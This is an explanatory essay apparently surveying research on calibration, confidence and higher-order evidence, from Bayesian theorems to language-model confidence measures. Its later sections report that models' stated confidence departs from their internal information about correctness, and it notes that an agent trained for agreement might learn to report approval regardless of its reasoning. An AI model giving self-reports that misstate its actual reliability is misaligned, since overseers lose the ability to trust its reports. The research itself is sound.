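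A normal agent accepts every update. A coherentist agent first finds the most probable state of the world under the updated probabilities and measures how well its parts fit together. It accepts the update only if this state is more coherent than the one it previously thought most probable. Justin and Trpin used three measures of coherence, with similar results. The simplest, due to Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability of the whole state by the product of the probabilities of its parts:

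$$\text{coherence} = \frac{P(A_1, \dots, A_n)}{P(A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n)}$$

Under the true probabilities, the most likely state is cloudy and raining, with the sprinkler off and the grass wet. Its probability is 0.324, compared with 0.113 if the four facts were independent, so its coherence is about 2.9.

Justin and Trpin varied the accuracy of the agents' starting beliefs by randomly shifting each true probability, by up to 0.05 for the most accurate starting beliefs and up to 0.40 for the least accurate. They corrupted between 5% and 30% of the data, either by flipping values at random or by drawing some observations from a biased version of the world. They ran every combination 50 times and scored each agent by how far its final probabilities were from the true ones, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

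The filter helped when 25% to 30% of the data contained random errors, even when the starting beliefs were poor. Random errors disrupt the pattern that links the four variables. If the agent fits its network to data with 30% of values flipped, the coherence of the most probable state falls from 2.9 to about 1.2, so an agent whose beliefs are already reasonably coherent will reject most of these updates. Justin and Trpin, who stopped their simulations after 50 steps, found that the filter slows the damage but doesn't prevent it, so the benefit depends partly on when the simulation stops.

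When noise was low and starting beliefs were poor, the filter hurt accuracy because it slowed learning from good data. It can also reject accurate evidence. If an agent's starting beliefs exaggerate the links between clouds, rain and wet grass, their coherence may be above 2.9. The agent would then reject even a perfectly accurate update, because the real world is less coherent than its beliefs.

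With systematically misleading data, the filter reduced accuracy at every setting, and did so most when the starting beliefs were poor. Justin and Trpin suggest that biased data can form a more coherent picture than the truth does. Once the agent accepts that picture, it starts rejecting accurate data that doesn't fit. They show one run in which an agent starts close to the truth and then drifts away.

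This explanation can't apply to every misleading source. Justin and Trpin imagine a sprinkler factory that plays down the role of rain by lowering the probability that rain alone wets the grass from 0.9 to 0.4. The most probable state in the factory's version is a rainy day with dry grass, and its coherence is only 2.2. A coherence filter should resist this version, so a more skilful deceiver would exaggerate a real pattern instead.

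The comparison also has a gap like the one in Rollwage and Fleming's study. The normal agent takes corrupted data at face value, but an agent that knew the error rate could correct for it and learn from data that the filter throws away. For example, if 30% of values are flipped and the sprinkler appears to be off in 58% of observations, the agent could calculate that it is actually off in (0.58 − 0.30)/0.40, or 70%, of them.

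### Better choices from worse beliefs

Some researchers defend confirmation bias because it brings more reward. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, simulated agents that repeatedly chose between two options, each paying 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. The agent saw both outcomes each time and adjusted its estimate $V$ of each option's value towards the outcome $R$:

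$$V_{new} = V + \alpha\,(R - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the estimate moves. A biased agent uses a higher rate, $\alpha_C$, for outcomes that support its choice, meaning good news about the option it chose or bad news about the other. It uses a lower rate, $\alpha_D$, for outcomes that count against its choice.

When the agent always picked the option with the higher estimate, the bias did not increase its reward. But when its choices were partly random, the best biased agents earned 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% more than an agent that averaged the rewards it had seen, at three increasing levels of randomness.

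The bias helps by exaggerating the difference between the options. Suppose they pay off with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. An unbiased agent learns these values, while an agent with learning rates of 0.35 and 0.15 comes to believe the better option pays about 0.8 and, by symmetry, the worse one about 0.2. In these simulations, the probability of choosing the better option depends on the difference between the estimates divided by a "temperature", which sets how random the choices are:

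$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_{better} - V_{worse})/\text{temperature}}}$$

At a temperature of 0.2, the agent chooses the better option 82% of the time with accurate estimates and 95% with exaggerated ones.

The biased agent thus earns more while holding less accurate beliefs. The error hurts the agent when it uses those beliefs for anything else. For example, it will refuse a guaranteed 0.75 per round because it expects 0.8 from an option that pays 0.65. Making its choices less random would be safer. Halving the temperature has the same effect on choices as doubling the difference between the estimates, and it leaves the estimates accurate. Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased agent with less noise could do equally well.

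A strong bias can also fix the agent on the wrong option. Write $b$ for the ratio $\alpha_C/\alpha_D$. For an agent that always picks its favourite, Lefebvre and colleagues' formulas imply that it multiplies the true odds of a payoff by $b$ for the option it favours and divides them by $b$ for the other. A false belief can sustain itself if

$$b > \sqrt{\frac{p_{better}/(1-p_{better})}{p_{worse}/(1-p_{worse})}}.$$

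With payoffs of 0.65 and 0.35, the threshold is 1.86, which the agent above exceeds with a ratio of 2.33. If it starts out favouring the worse option, its estimates settle around 0.56 for that option and 0.44 for the better one, even though it sees the results of both every round. Random choices or a run of luck may eventually reverse this preference.

The benefit also depends on seeing what reward the other option would have given. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) simulated agents that saw only their own outcomes and those of other group members. A moderate bias raised rewards in most conditions. It did not raise them for lone agents when the two options gave rewards 60% and 40% of the time, or for groups of fewer than four when both options gave rewards often. With a stronger bias,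 groups needed more members to outperform unbiased groups.

*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) makes a different argument, about which evidence to look for. In its model, the source most likely to prevent a wrong choice is one that leans towards what the agent already believes. The agent still updates fully on what that source reports, so the model doesn't support discounting evidence after it arrives.

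It is also uncertain how much of this bias people have. The evidence that people learn faster from confirming outcomes comes largely from fitting models with constant learning rates to their choices. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality*, fitted the same kind of model to a simulated unbiased Bayesian learner and found the same apparent bias. The Bayesian learner's learning rate falls to $1/(t+3)$ after $t$ observations of an option. The learner therefore switches options less often over time, and a model with constant rates can reproduce that only by adding a bias.

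## Can an agent tell from the inside whether its accuracy estimate is right?

If someone has marked the 90% agent's past answers, it can check its estimate by counting how many were right. Otherwise it has only its own beliefs to use, and a Bayesian agent that relies on them will always conclude that its confidence is accurate. The statistician A. P. Dawid proved this in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) and wrote that the result had shaken his confidence in the theory.

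### Dawid's theorem

Dawid considers a forecaster who every day, forever, gives a probability of rain for the next day. The forecaster starts from a fixed prior, remembers everything and updates by Bayes' rule, so each forecast takes account of how all the earlier ones turned out.

A checker then picks some of the days and compares the share on which it rained with the average forecast. She can use any rule, provided that she picks each day before seeing its weather. She might take every day, every day after a wet one, or every day with a forecast close to 30%. Write $p_k$ for the share of rainy days among her picks up to day $k$, and $\bar F_k$ for the average forecast on those days. If she goes on picking days forever, the forecaster's own probability is 1 that

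$$p_k - \bar F_k \to 0.$$

When she picks the days with forecasts close to 30%, it rains on close to 30% of them, which is calibration in the usual sense.

For the proof, let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains on the $i$-th day she picks and 0 if it doesn't, and let $F_i$ be the forecast. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the error $Y_i - F_i$ averages zero whatever happened before, because $F_i$ is his probability of rain given everything that happened before. Errors in opposite directions should therefore cancel in the long run. To show that they do, Dawid divides the $i$-th error by $i$ and adds up the results. No error has a variance above 1/4, so the variance of the total is at most

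$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2^2} + \tfrac{1}{3^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41.$$

If a sum of unpredictable terms has bounded variance, it converges to a finite value, and the unweighted average of the errors then converges to zero.

### Why the certainty is no evidence

The proof uses the forecaster's own probabilities at every step, so it shows only what he believes about himself. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, so by the theorem this person is certain that he is calibrated, even though he will probably be wrong within a week.

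A coherent forecaster is certain that he is calibrated, whether or not he is. Because this certainty is equally likely in either case, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's opinion of the forecaster.

He also can't adjust his forecasts to offset his past errors. Suppose that each day he names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. If 80 of the first 100 days turn out hotter, an onlooker would suspect that his estimates run low. But by his own probabilities, the 100 results are like tosses of a fair coin, so he must treat the 80 hotter days as a fluke with a probability of less than one in a billion and no bearing on day 101. He already took the first 100 days into account when he named the next temperature, so correcting it again would give the same event two different probabilities. Dawid concludes that a forecaster who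 recalibrates in this setting is incoherent.

An agent can get around this by treating its first impression as an instrument reading rather than as its credence. Suppose it starts with a Beta(9,1) distribution over how often it is right when it feels 90% sure. If 70 of the next 100 such answers are right, the distribution becomes Beta(79,31), and the agent should now be 72% sure when it has that feeling. This correction is coherent and sensible, but the theorem then applies to the corrected figure, so the agent is certain that its 72% is calibrated, even if the questions have since become harder.

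The theorem also requires the forecaster to learn the outcomes. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and a forecaster thinks these are equally likely. He has to forecast 100 tosses without seeing any of them. He gives heads a probability of 50% each time, although he knows that heads will come up either every time or never. If he saw one toss, he would get the rest right.

Dawid wants a theory of rationality to forbid giving zero probability to something that can happen, and miscalibration does happen. He recommends that a forecaster treat his own probabilities like the output of a medical diagnosis program, which people use while it works and replace when it fails. He admits that this is incoherent and may not lead to better forecasts. Kadane sees less of a problem, because the theorem is about an infinite future, no finite run of results can contradict it, and Dawid doesn't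 specify how bad a run should persuade the forecaster to change. For the same reasons, the theorem can't help an agent that has answered 100 questions decide whether to trust its confidence in the next answer.

### Opponents that defeat any forecaster

Dawid thought it possible but doubtful that some prior would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) ruled this out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. He makes the chance of rain depend on the forecast but never equal it. For example, it might rain with probability 0.1 whenever the forecast is 0.9. Among days with the same forecast, the share of rainy days then approaches the actual chance of rain instead of the forecast. In an even simpler counterexample, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

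People, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts. Someone who collects questions that an agent answers confidently but wrongly, and then asks more like them, acts much like Oakes's opponent.

Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, argues that miscalibration is the normal case. The argument can be framed as a game in which two players take turns adding a finite run of wet and dry days to a weather record. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the resulting infinite record, and the second wants to prevent it. On each of her turns, the second player makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, until the average error is at least 0.25 on the low forecasts or below −0.25 on the high ones. She gets infinitely many turns, so at least one of the two averages never settles at zero, whatever the first player does. In topology, a set of records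 is negligibly small if the second player can always keep the infinite record out of it. By that standard, every forecaster is calibrated on only a negligible set of records.

A set that is negligible in this sense can still be highly probable. For example, the sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles at one half form a negligible set, because the second player can prevent settling by adding longer and longer runs of heads. Yet for a fair coin, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1. Belot's result therefore doesn't show that a given forecaster will probably be miscalibrated.

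He has a better argument in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), which compares problems of different difficulty. An agent estimating a coin's bias will get it right in the long run, whatever the bias is, if its prior doesn't exclude any range of possibilities. But when the process has infinitely many possible outcomes, typical agents fail for typical hypotheses. The agents are certain of success in both cases. In reply, *Pride and Probability* describes several classes of problem in which success is typical, but also shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it isn't. An agent therefore can't tell from its certainty which kind of problem it faces.

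### Calibration on any sequence, using outcomes

Oakes's opponent needs to know the forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on every possible sequence. The opponent may know how likely the forecaster is to choose each forecast, but must choose the weather without seeing which one was drawn.

The forecaster's calibration score is the squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on days with that forecast, averaged over all days. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a proof in three steps:

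1. Suppose the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, which may itself be random. He could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest $1/k$, for instance the nearest tenth. Over a long enough run his expected score would be no more than about $1/k$.
2. So for every plan the opponent might adopt, the forecaster has a good reply.
3. The minimax theorem of game theory says that, in a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain, it doesn't matter which side has to reveal its random plan first. There must therefore be one random plan for the forecaster that does well against every opponent.

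The order of events is essential because an opponent that sees the actual forecast before choosing the weather can make the error at least 50% every time, as *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains.

This method also doesn't let an agent check itself from the inside, because each forecast depends on a record of past outcomes. Passing the test doesn't show that the forecaster knows anything about the weather, either. If dry and wet days alternate, forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is forecasting 0% on dry days and 100% on wet ones. The forecaster who always says 50% is like the flat learner, whose confidence was 0.60 on every answer.

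A stricter checker could catch the first forecaster by looking separately at days that follow a wet day. But for any list of such checks that a computer could run, even an infinite one, some randomized method passes them all in the long run. Foster and Vohra also report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would nearly always pass such a test, then a forecaster who knows only the test can nearly always pass it too. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that an agent can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, especially if the agent was built to achieve one.

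### Trust in one's own later beliefs

Dawid's forecaster instantly knows everything that follows from his beliefs, but much of a real agent's uncertainty is about what its own reasoning would show if it had time to finish. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", while a slower process proves theorems one by one.

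"Logical Induction" defines good reasoning in terms of a market, where a program's probability for a claim is the price of a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The program is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast method and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices. Many good properties follow from this condition. For example, if the prices kept rising in a way that a fast method could predict, a trader could repeatedly buy early and sell late, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making this mistake.

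Logical inductors learn what their own current probabilities are, and they learn to trust their later probabilities more than their current ones. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a claim a probability above 0.9, then under that supposition it already gives the claim a probability of at least about 0.9. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), it also doesn't expect its later beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction. This resembles Skyrms's condition for a genuine learning experience.

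The program can examine its later probabilities only with limited precision, so the cut-off at 0.9 is slightly blurred. With perfect precision, a mathematical sentence could have the same effect as Oakes's opponent. Such a sentence is true exactly when the program's probability for it is below one half, so no sharp, exactly known probability for it could be right.

These guarantees hold only in the limit, or approximately after a long time, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their bounds on that time poor. They also prove that changing the program's probabilities on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A program could therefore assign 99% probability to every claim for its first million days and still have all the guarantees. Its trust in its later beliefs would eventually be justified, but an observer on day 1,000 could not tell when. The program also depends on a supply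 of proven theorems, which are the outcomes in this setting.

### When the warning is about the agent's own reasoning

An agent that can't certify its own reliability may still receive evidence about it. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, gives the example of Aisha, a pilot who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads her instruments, does a complicated calculation and concludes that she does. The readings do support this conclusion to a degree of 0.99. Then she realizes that at her altitude she may be short of oxygen, which would impair her reasoning. Pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude reach the correct conclusion only half the time. Should she be 99% or 50% sure that she has enough fuel?

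Her instrument readings are first-order evidence, which bears directly on the fuel. The fact about altitude is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether she has reasoned well. If she accepts that her conclusion is probably unjustified but still believes it, philosophers call her epistemically akratic.

Defenders of defeat views think that the warning removes her justification, even though her reasoning was sound. The best argument for this is that if she may ignore this warning, she may ignore any number of them. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, imagines that Alison learns two facts about who went to a party and deduces a third. Her friend Ben, who is at least as good at logic, knows the same two facts but thinks that the third doesn't follow. Alison could argue that the two facts are true, that they imply the third, and that Ben must therefore be wrong this time. Her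 argument is valid and its premises are not in dispute. But she could use it to dismiss any number of people like Ben, however good their records, so it can't be a reasonable reply.

Christensen's remedy, a principle called Independence, requires Alison to set aside the reasoning that Ben disputes when she judges how likely she is to be wrong. She can then treat her own opinion like a thermometer reading. If she and Ben are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, her confidence should fall to 50% when they disagree. If she instead learns that someone has given her a drug that makes such deductions wrong 20% of the time, her confidence should fall to about 80%. The correction can also raise an estimate. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60%, and then remembers that he is planning a picnic and is prone to wishful thinking, should raise his estimate.

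Christensen admits that nobody has specified exactly which reasoning Independence requires the agent to set aside. If the agent sets aside too much, it may have nothing left with which to assess the warning. An agent that follows the policy also gives up some well-supported conclusions whenever a warning is misleading.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) attributes the right-reason view to the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, who holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. On this view, if Aisha's readings support the conclusion that she has enough fuel, she should keep that belief and drop the judgement that it is unjustified. The view gives her credit for reasoning well and explains why akrasia is irrational. But it gives her no usable advice, because a pilot who had got the calculation wrong would be just as sure that she had reasoned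 well.

On level-splitting views, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio defends, Aisha's belief about the fuel and her doubt about her reasoning can both be justified. The argument is that they answer different questions, since her state of mind doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank and her instruments don't measure her oxygen supply. The problem is that if she combines the two, she could conclude that she has enough fuel, that her evidence doesn't support this, and that her evidence must therefore be misleading on this occasion. She could then dismiss every warning about her reasoning by relying on that same reasoning. Christensen finds it odd to believe something while thinking that the evidence is against it, but came to think that such akrasia is sometimes rationally required.

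### Following a plan and making one

Schoenfield asks which response would make Aisha's beliefs more accurate. The answer depends on what happens when people try to carry out the response. The figures in the table, calculated from the example, are the average squared distance between a pilot's credence and the truth, so lower is better.

| What the pilots do | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Each has the credence her readings support | 0.01 |
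| Each is 99% sure of the conclusion she reached | 0.49 |
| Each is 50% sure | 0.25 |

We usually evaluate a rule by assuming that people follow it perfectly, as in the first row. By that standard, Aisha should ignore the warning and stay at 99%. But pilots who plan to follow this rule at high altitude will end up in the second row, because half of them misread what their evidence supports. If we evaluate the rule as a plan, allowing for how people will carry it out, Aisha should drop to 50%.

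Schoenfield notes that pilots' inability to follow the first rule reliably is not a sufficient objection to it. Parents may be unable to judge their child's musical talent fairly, but their evidence still supports some opinion of it, and any other opinion is irrational. Her solution is to change the standard of evaluation. A critic who thinks rationality means responding correctly to evidence can reject this change and say that the new standard is only a standard for managing a poor reasoner.

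For a designer of learning agents, the second standard seems more useful, because a rule does no good if the agent can't carry it out. Using this standard requires a list of the available plans and a figure like the 50%, which comes from comparing pilots' conclusions with the facts. Lasonen-Aarnio, who defends level-splitting, concedes that people who ignore credible warnings are open to criticism, since warnings are usually right and a habit of heeding them would serve better. Heeding only the accurate warnings would be better still, but she thinks people normally can't do this, because they would have to be sensitive to mistakes they had failed to notice.

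### A reliable critic that is wrong where it counts

Agolli argues that an artificial agent might have this ability. In his example, the agent examines a software library and correctly concludes that one function has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that such investigations are usually defective, but does not find a specific mistake. The agent has a separate process that judges whether its conclusions are justified, and this self-assessment accepts the warning. Many designers would add a veto, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

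Suppose the agent receives such warnings about 1,000 conclusions, of which 900 are ill-founded because the reasoning behind them was defective and 100 are well-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns a point, keeping an ill-founded one loses a point, and dropping either scores zero. An agent that keeps everything scores −800 and one that drops everything scores 0, so an agent with no further information should drop every conclusion it is warned about.

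Suppose the agent also has an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, that is present in 95 of the 100 well-founded cases and 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50.

To see how good a signal has to be, let $g$ be the share of warned conclusions that are well-founded. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the probabilities of the signal in well-founded and ill-founded cases, $v$ the value of keeping a good conclusion and $w$ the cost of keeping a bad one. Following the signal earns $g s_1 v - (1-g) s_0 w$ per case on average, which beats dropping everything if

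$$\frac{s_1}{s_0} > \frac{(1-g)\,w}{g\,v}.$$

The left-hand side is the signal's likelihood ratio. With $g = 0.1$ and equal stakes, the threshold is 9, and the signal's ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. After the warning, the odds for the conclusion are 1 to 9. The signal multiplies these odds by 19, giving 19 to 9, or a probability of 68%.

The self-assessment has no access to the signal, but Agolli gives it a separate cue, such as the result of a fallible check on one step of the reasoning. It approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

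| Signal | Check | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | favourable | 38 | 1 | keeps | approves |
| present | unfavourable | 57 | 44 | keeps | rejects |
| absent | favourable | 2 | 19 | drops | approves |
| absent | unfavourable | 3 | 836 | drops | rejects |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, made up of 40 well-founded conclusions and 880 ill-founded ones. But even without a veto, the agent would have dropped most of the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. A veto changes the outcome only for the 101 conclusions in the second row. Enforcing it removes 57 good conclusions and 44 bad ones, which lowers the score from 50 to 37.

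A gate, including one that rejects outside evidence, therefore has to be judged on the cases where it changes the answer. If a gate protects the 90%-accurate agent's answer against two 80%-accurate sources, it makes a difference only when both sources contradict the agent. In those cases, the agent is right 36% of the time.

This lesson is not a reason to prefer the agent's original conclusion to its critic. Only 60 of the 940 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects are well-founded, so the signal needs a likelihood ratio above 880/60, or about 14.7, to justify overruling it. Suppose the signal were present in only 60% of well-founded cases, with everything else unchanged. Its likelihood ratio would be 12, high enough to beat dropping everything but too low to overrule the self-assessment. The agent would score 15 without the veto and 23 with it.

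Whether the veto is worthwhile depends just as much on how much harm a bad conclusion does relative to the benefit of a good one. In the disputed cases, the agent without the veto keeps 57 good conclusions and 44 bad ones, so the veto becomes worthwhile once a bad conclusion subtracts about 1.3 times as much from the score as a good one adds. If it subtracts twice as much, the veto raises the score from 5 to 36.

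### Sending disputes to verification

An agent that sees only a conflict between its conclusion and its self-assessment can't tell which to change. Agolli contrasts the security example with an auditing agent that decides an invoice was paid twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent keeps this conclusion even though its self-assessment rightly rejects it. The conflict looks the same to the agent as in the security example, but here it should drop its conclusion.

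Training an agent to make its self-assessment and its conclusions agree is risky for the same reason. The agent could learn to reason better or just to approve whatever it keeps. In the second case, its self-assessment would no longer add any information to its conclusions.

Agolli's alternative is to treat an objection as a reason to check. Suppose the agent also has to report its conclusions, with the same points at stake. It can have a conclusion verified before reporting it, and withhold it if the reasoning is defective, but it loses 0.2 points for each check. If a conclusion is well-founded with probability $q$, the expected score is $2q - 1$ for reporting it unchecked and $q - 0.2$ for checking it first. Checking is therefore better when the risk of error, $1 - q$, is above 0.2. That risk is 44 in 101 for the conclusions the self-assessment disputes, but only 1 in 39 for those it approves.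 Checking only the disputed conclusions earns 73.8 points from reporting, compared with 50 for reporting all 140 unchecked. The self-assessment is thus useful for deciding what to check, even though using it as a veto would do harm.

He would also give the self-assessment access to the signal, or to a record of how often the agent was right to keep a conclusion after a warning. With the signal, the self-assessment would estimate the accuracy of the disputed conclusions at 56% and approve them, so the conflict would disappear without any loss. It should still keep its independent checks, because otherwise it could not catch the agent's mistakes.

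Agolli says nobody has shown that any current system has this structure. Some experiments suggest that language models have information about their errors that is missing from their self-reports. But these experiments measure whether answers are correct, while his argument requires a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, and that signal must still work after a credible warning.

He proposes four tests:

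- Measure how well a candidate signal separates sound from defective reasoning among the warned conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. The test set should include true conclusions from bad reasoning and false ones from good reasoning, and no classifier should have trained on it.
- Change the signal artificially and see whether the agent keeps different conclusions while its self-assessment stays the same. Then change the evaluator's record and look for the reverse.
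- Compare a veto, training for agreement, and a self-assessment that can use the signal, each against a matched control on the same investigations.
- Ask the agent about its errors in several ways, to find out whether its judgement has changed or it has only learned to report approval.

The first and third tests need investigations whose soundness the experimenters already know.

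## How well do language models estimate their own accuracy, and what can recalibration repair?

A language model can give several different confidence figures for the same answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares two of them in five models. The confidence the models stated in words averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and was 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the probabilities they assigned to their answers. A gate that accepts or rejects evidence using one figure can therefore make very different decisions from a gate that uses the other.

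### Five ways to get a confidence figure

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Connecticut and answers "Hartford".

- Token probability is the probability the model gave to "Hartford" as it wrote the word. It measures how strongly the model preferred that wording, so it can be low for a right answer that has several good phrasings.
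- P(True) comes from showing the model its answer, asking whether it is true, and reading off the probability of the word "true". It measures the model's judgement of a finished answer.
- Stated confidence is the percentage a model gives when someone asks for one. This percentage is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often those people are right.
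- Agreement is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. It measures consistency, so a mistake that the model makes every time gets full confidence.
- A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether the answer is right from the numbers inside the network. It measures how much information about correctness is there to extract, even if the model makes no use of it.

Only the probe needs answers already marked as right or wrong, and it also needs access to the network's internals. Many commercial providers don't even reveal token probabilities, so outsiders can use only the model's stated confidence and the agreement among its answers.

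Kadavath and colleagues did much of the early work in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They studied P(True), the probability a model gives that its proposed answer is correct, and P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, which it can estimate before proposing one. They found models fairly well calibrated when asked to judge their own answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes.

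### Comparing the methods on the same answers

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these methods on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC, the measure of discrimination from the first section, for one of these models, Mistral-7b-instruct. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Winobias tests whether a model can tell who a pronoun refers to.

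| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

All three rows use the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence. The choice of tokens affects the scores a lot. On TriviaQA, a probe on the last token of the response scored only 0.71, and P(True) in its usual form scored 0.66. On Winobias, P(True) did worse than chance, tending to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

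The gap between 0.85 and 0.74 doesn't by itself show that the model has more information than it reports, because the probe was trained on marked answers to the same kind of question and P(True) was not. Orgad and colleagues provide better evidence with a second experiment, in which the model answered each question 30 times and the probe chose among the answers. Accuracy improved on all three tasks, and it rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of trivia questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer.

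*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that a model's stated confidence does not reflect its internal information about accuracy. Inside the network, the directions that track accuracy and stated confidence are almost at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04), about as unrelated as two random directions in such a large space. Shifting the stated confidence towards the internal estimate substantially reduced calibration error.

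Token probabilities also did better than stated confidence in newer models that answer without reasoning first. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four such models on two multiple-choice question sets. AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.80 for token probabilities and between 0.51 and 0.68 for stated confidence. On one set, Gemma 4 31B gave a stated confidence of 100% for more than 98% of its answers, so these scores could hardly rank them.

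### Stated confidence in recent models

The ranking of methods can reverse in stronger models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports these figures for stated confidence on three sets of tests, with AUROC first and expected calibration error (ECE) second.

| Model | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 / 0.12 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.62 / 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.81 / 0.08 | 0.66 / 0.22 | 0.75 / 0.16 |
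| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.81 / 0.09 | 0.67 / 0.26 | 0.71 / 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 / 0.03 | 0.70 / 0.06 | 0.67 / 0.08 |

On the first set, agreement among ten attempts separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Asking the models for their confidence gave a higher AUROC at about a tenth of the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was well calibrated on all three sets, but its confidence was much less useful for identifying wrong answers on the second and third than on the first.

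ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-choice questions about physical scenes, precise arithmetic, exact words in famous books and facts that nobody could look up. They scored stated confidence by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

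The Brier score improves with accuracy as well as self-knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by giving every answer a confidence of 0.827. Its actual score was lower, and therefore better, at 0.103, which means its confidence tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The two leading models tie to three decimal places, so comparing them gives little support to ffrench-Constant and colleagues' conclusion that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

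Calibration is much worse on harder questions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Their ECE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. Gemini 3 Flash had an average stated confidence of 89% and an ECE of 0.50.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the model is prompted. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three older models to answer as an expert, a layperson or a member of some demographic group. The models' confidence followed stereotypes about these people, but the accuracy of their answers stayed the same. Asking for confidence first, and then for the answer in a separate prompt, made the models significantly less overconfident.

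### Does confidence decide whether a model answers?

A model that abstains when unsure applies a hard gate to its own answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-choice questions, then asked them again with a fifth option to abstain. The model's token probabilities from the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second far better than question difficulty did. When the probability of the chosen answer was 0.1 higher, the chance of abstaining was about 12 percentage points lower.

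The same study tested whether confidence causally affects abstention in another model, Gemma 3 27B. It calculated the difference between the model's average internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model was answering. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest subtraction to 7.0% with the strongest addition.

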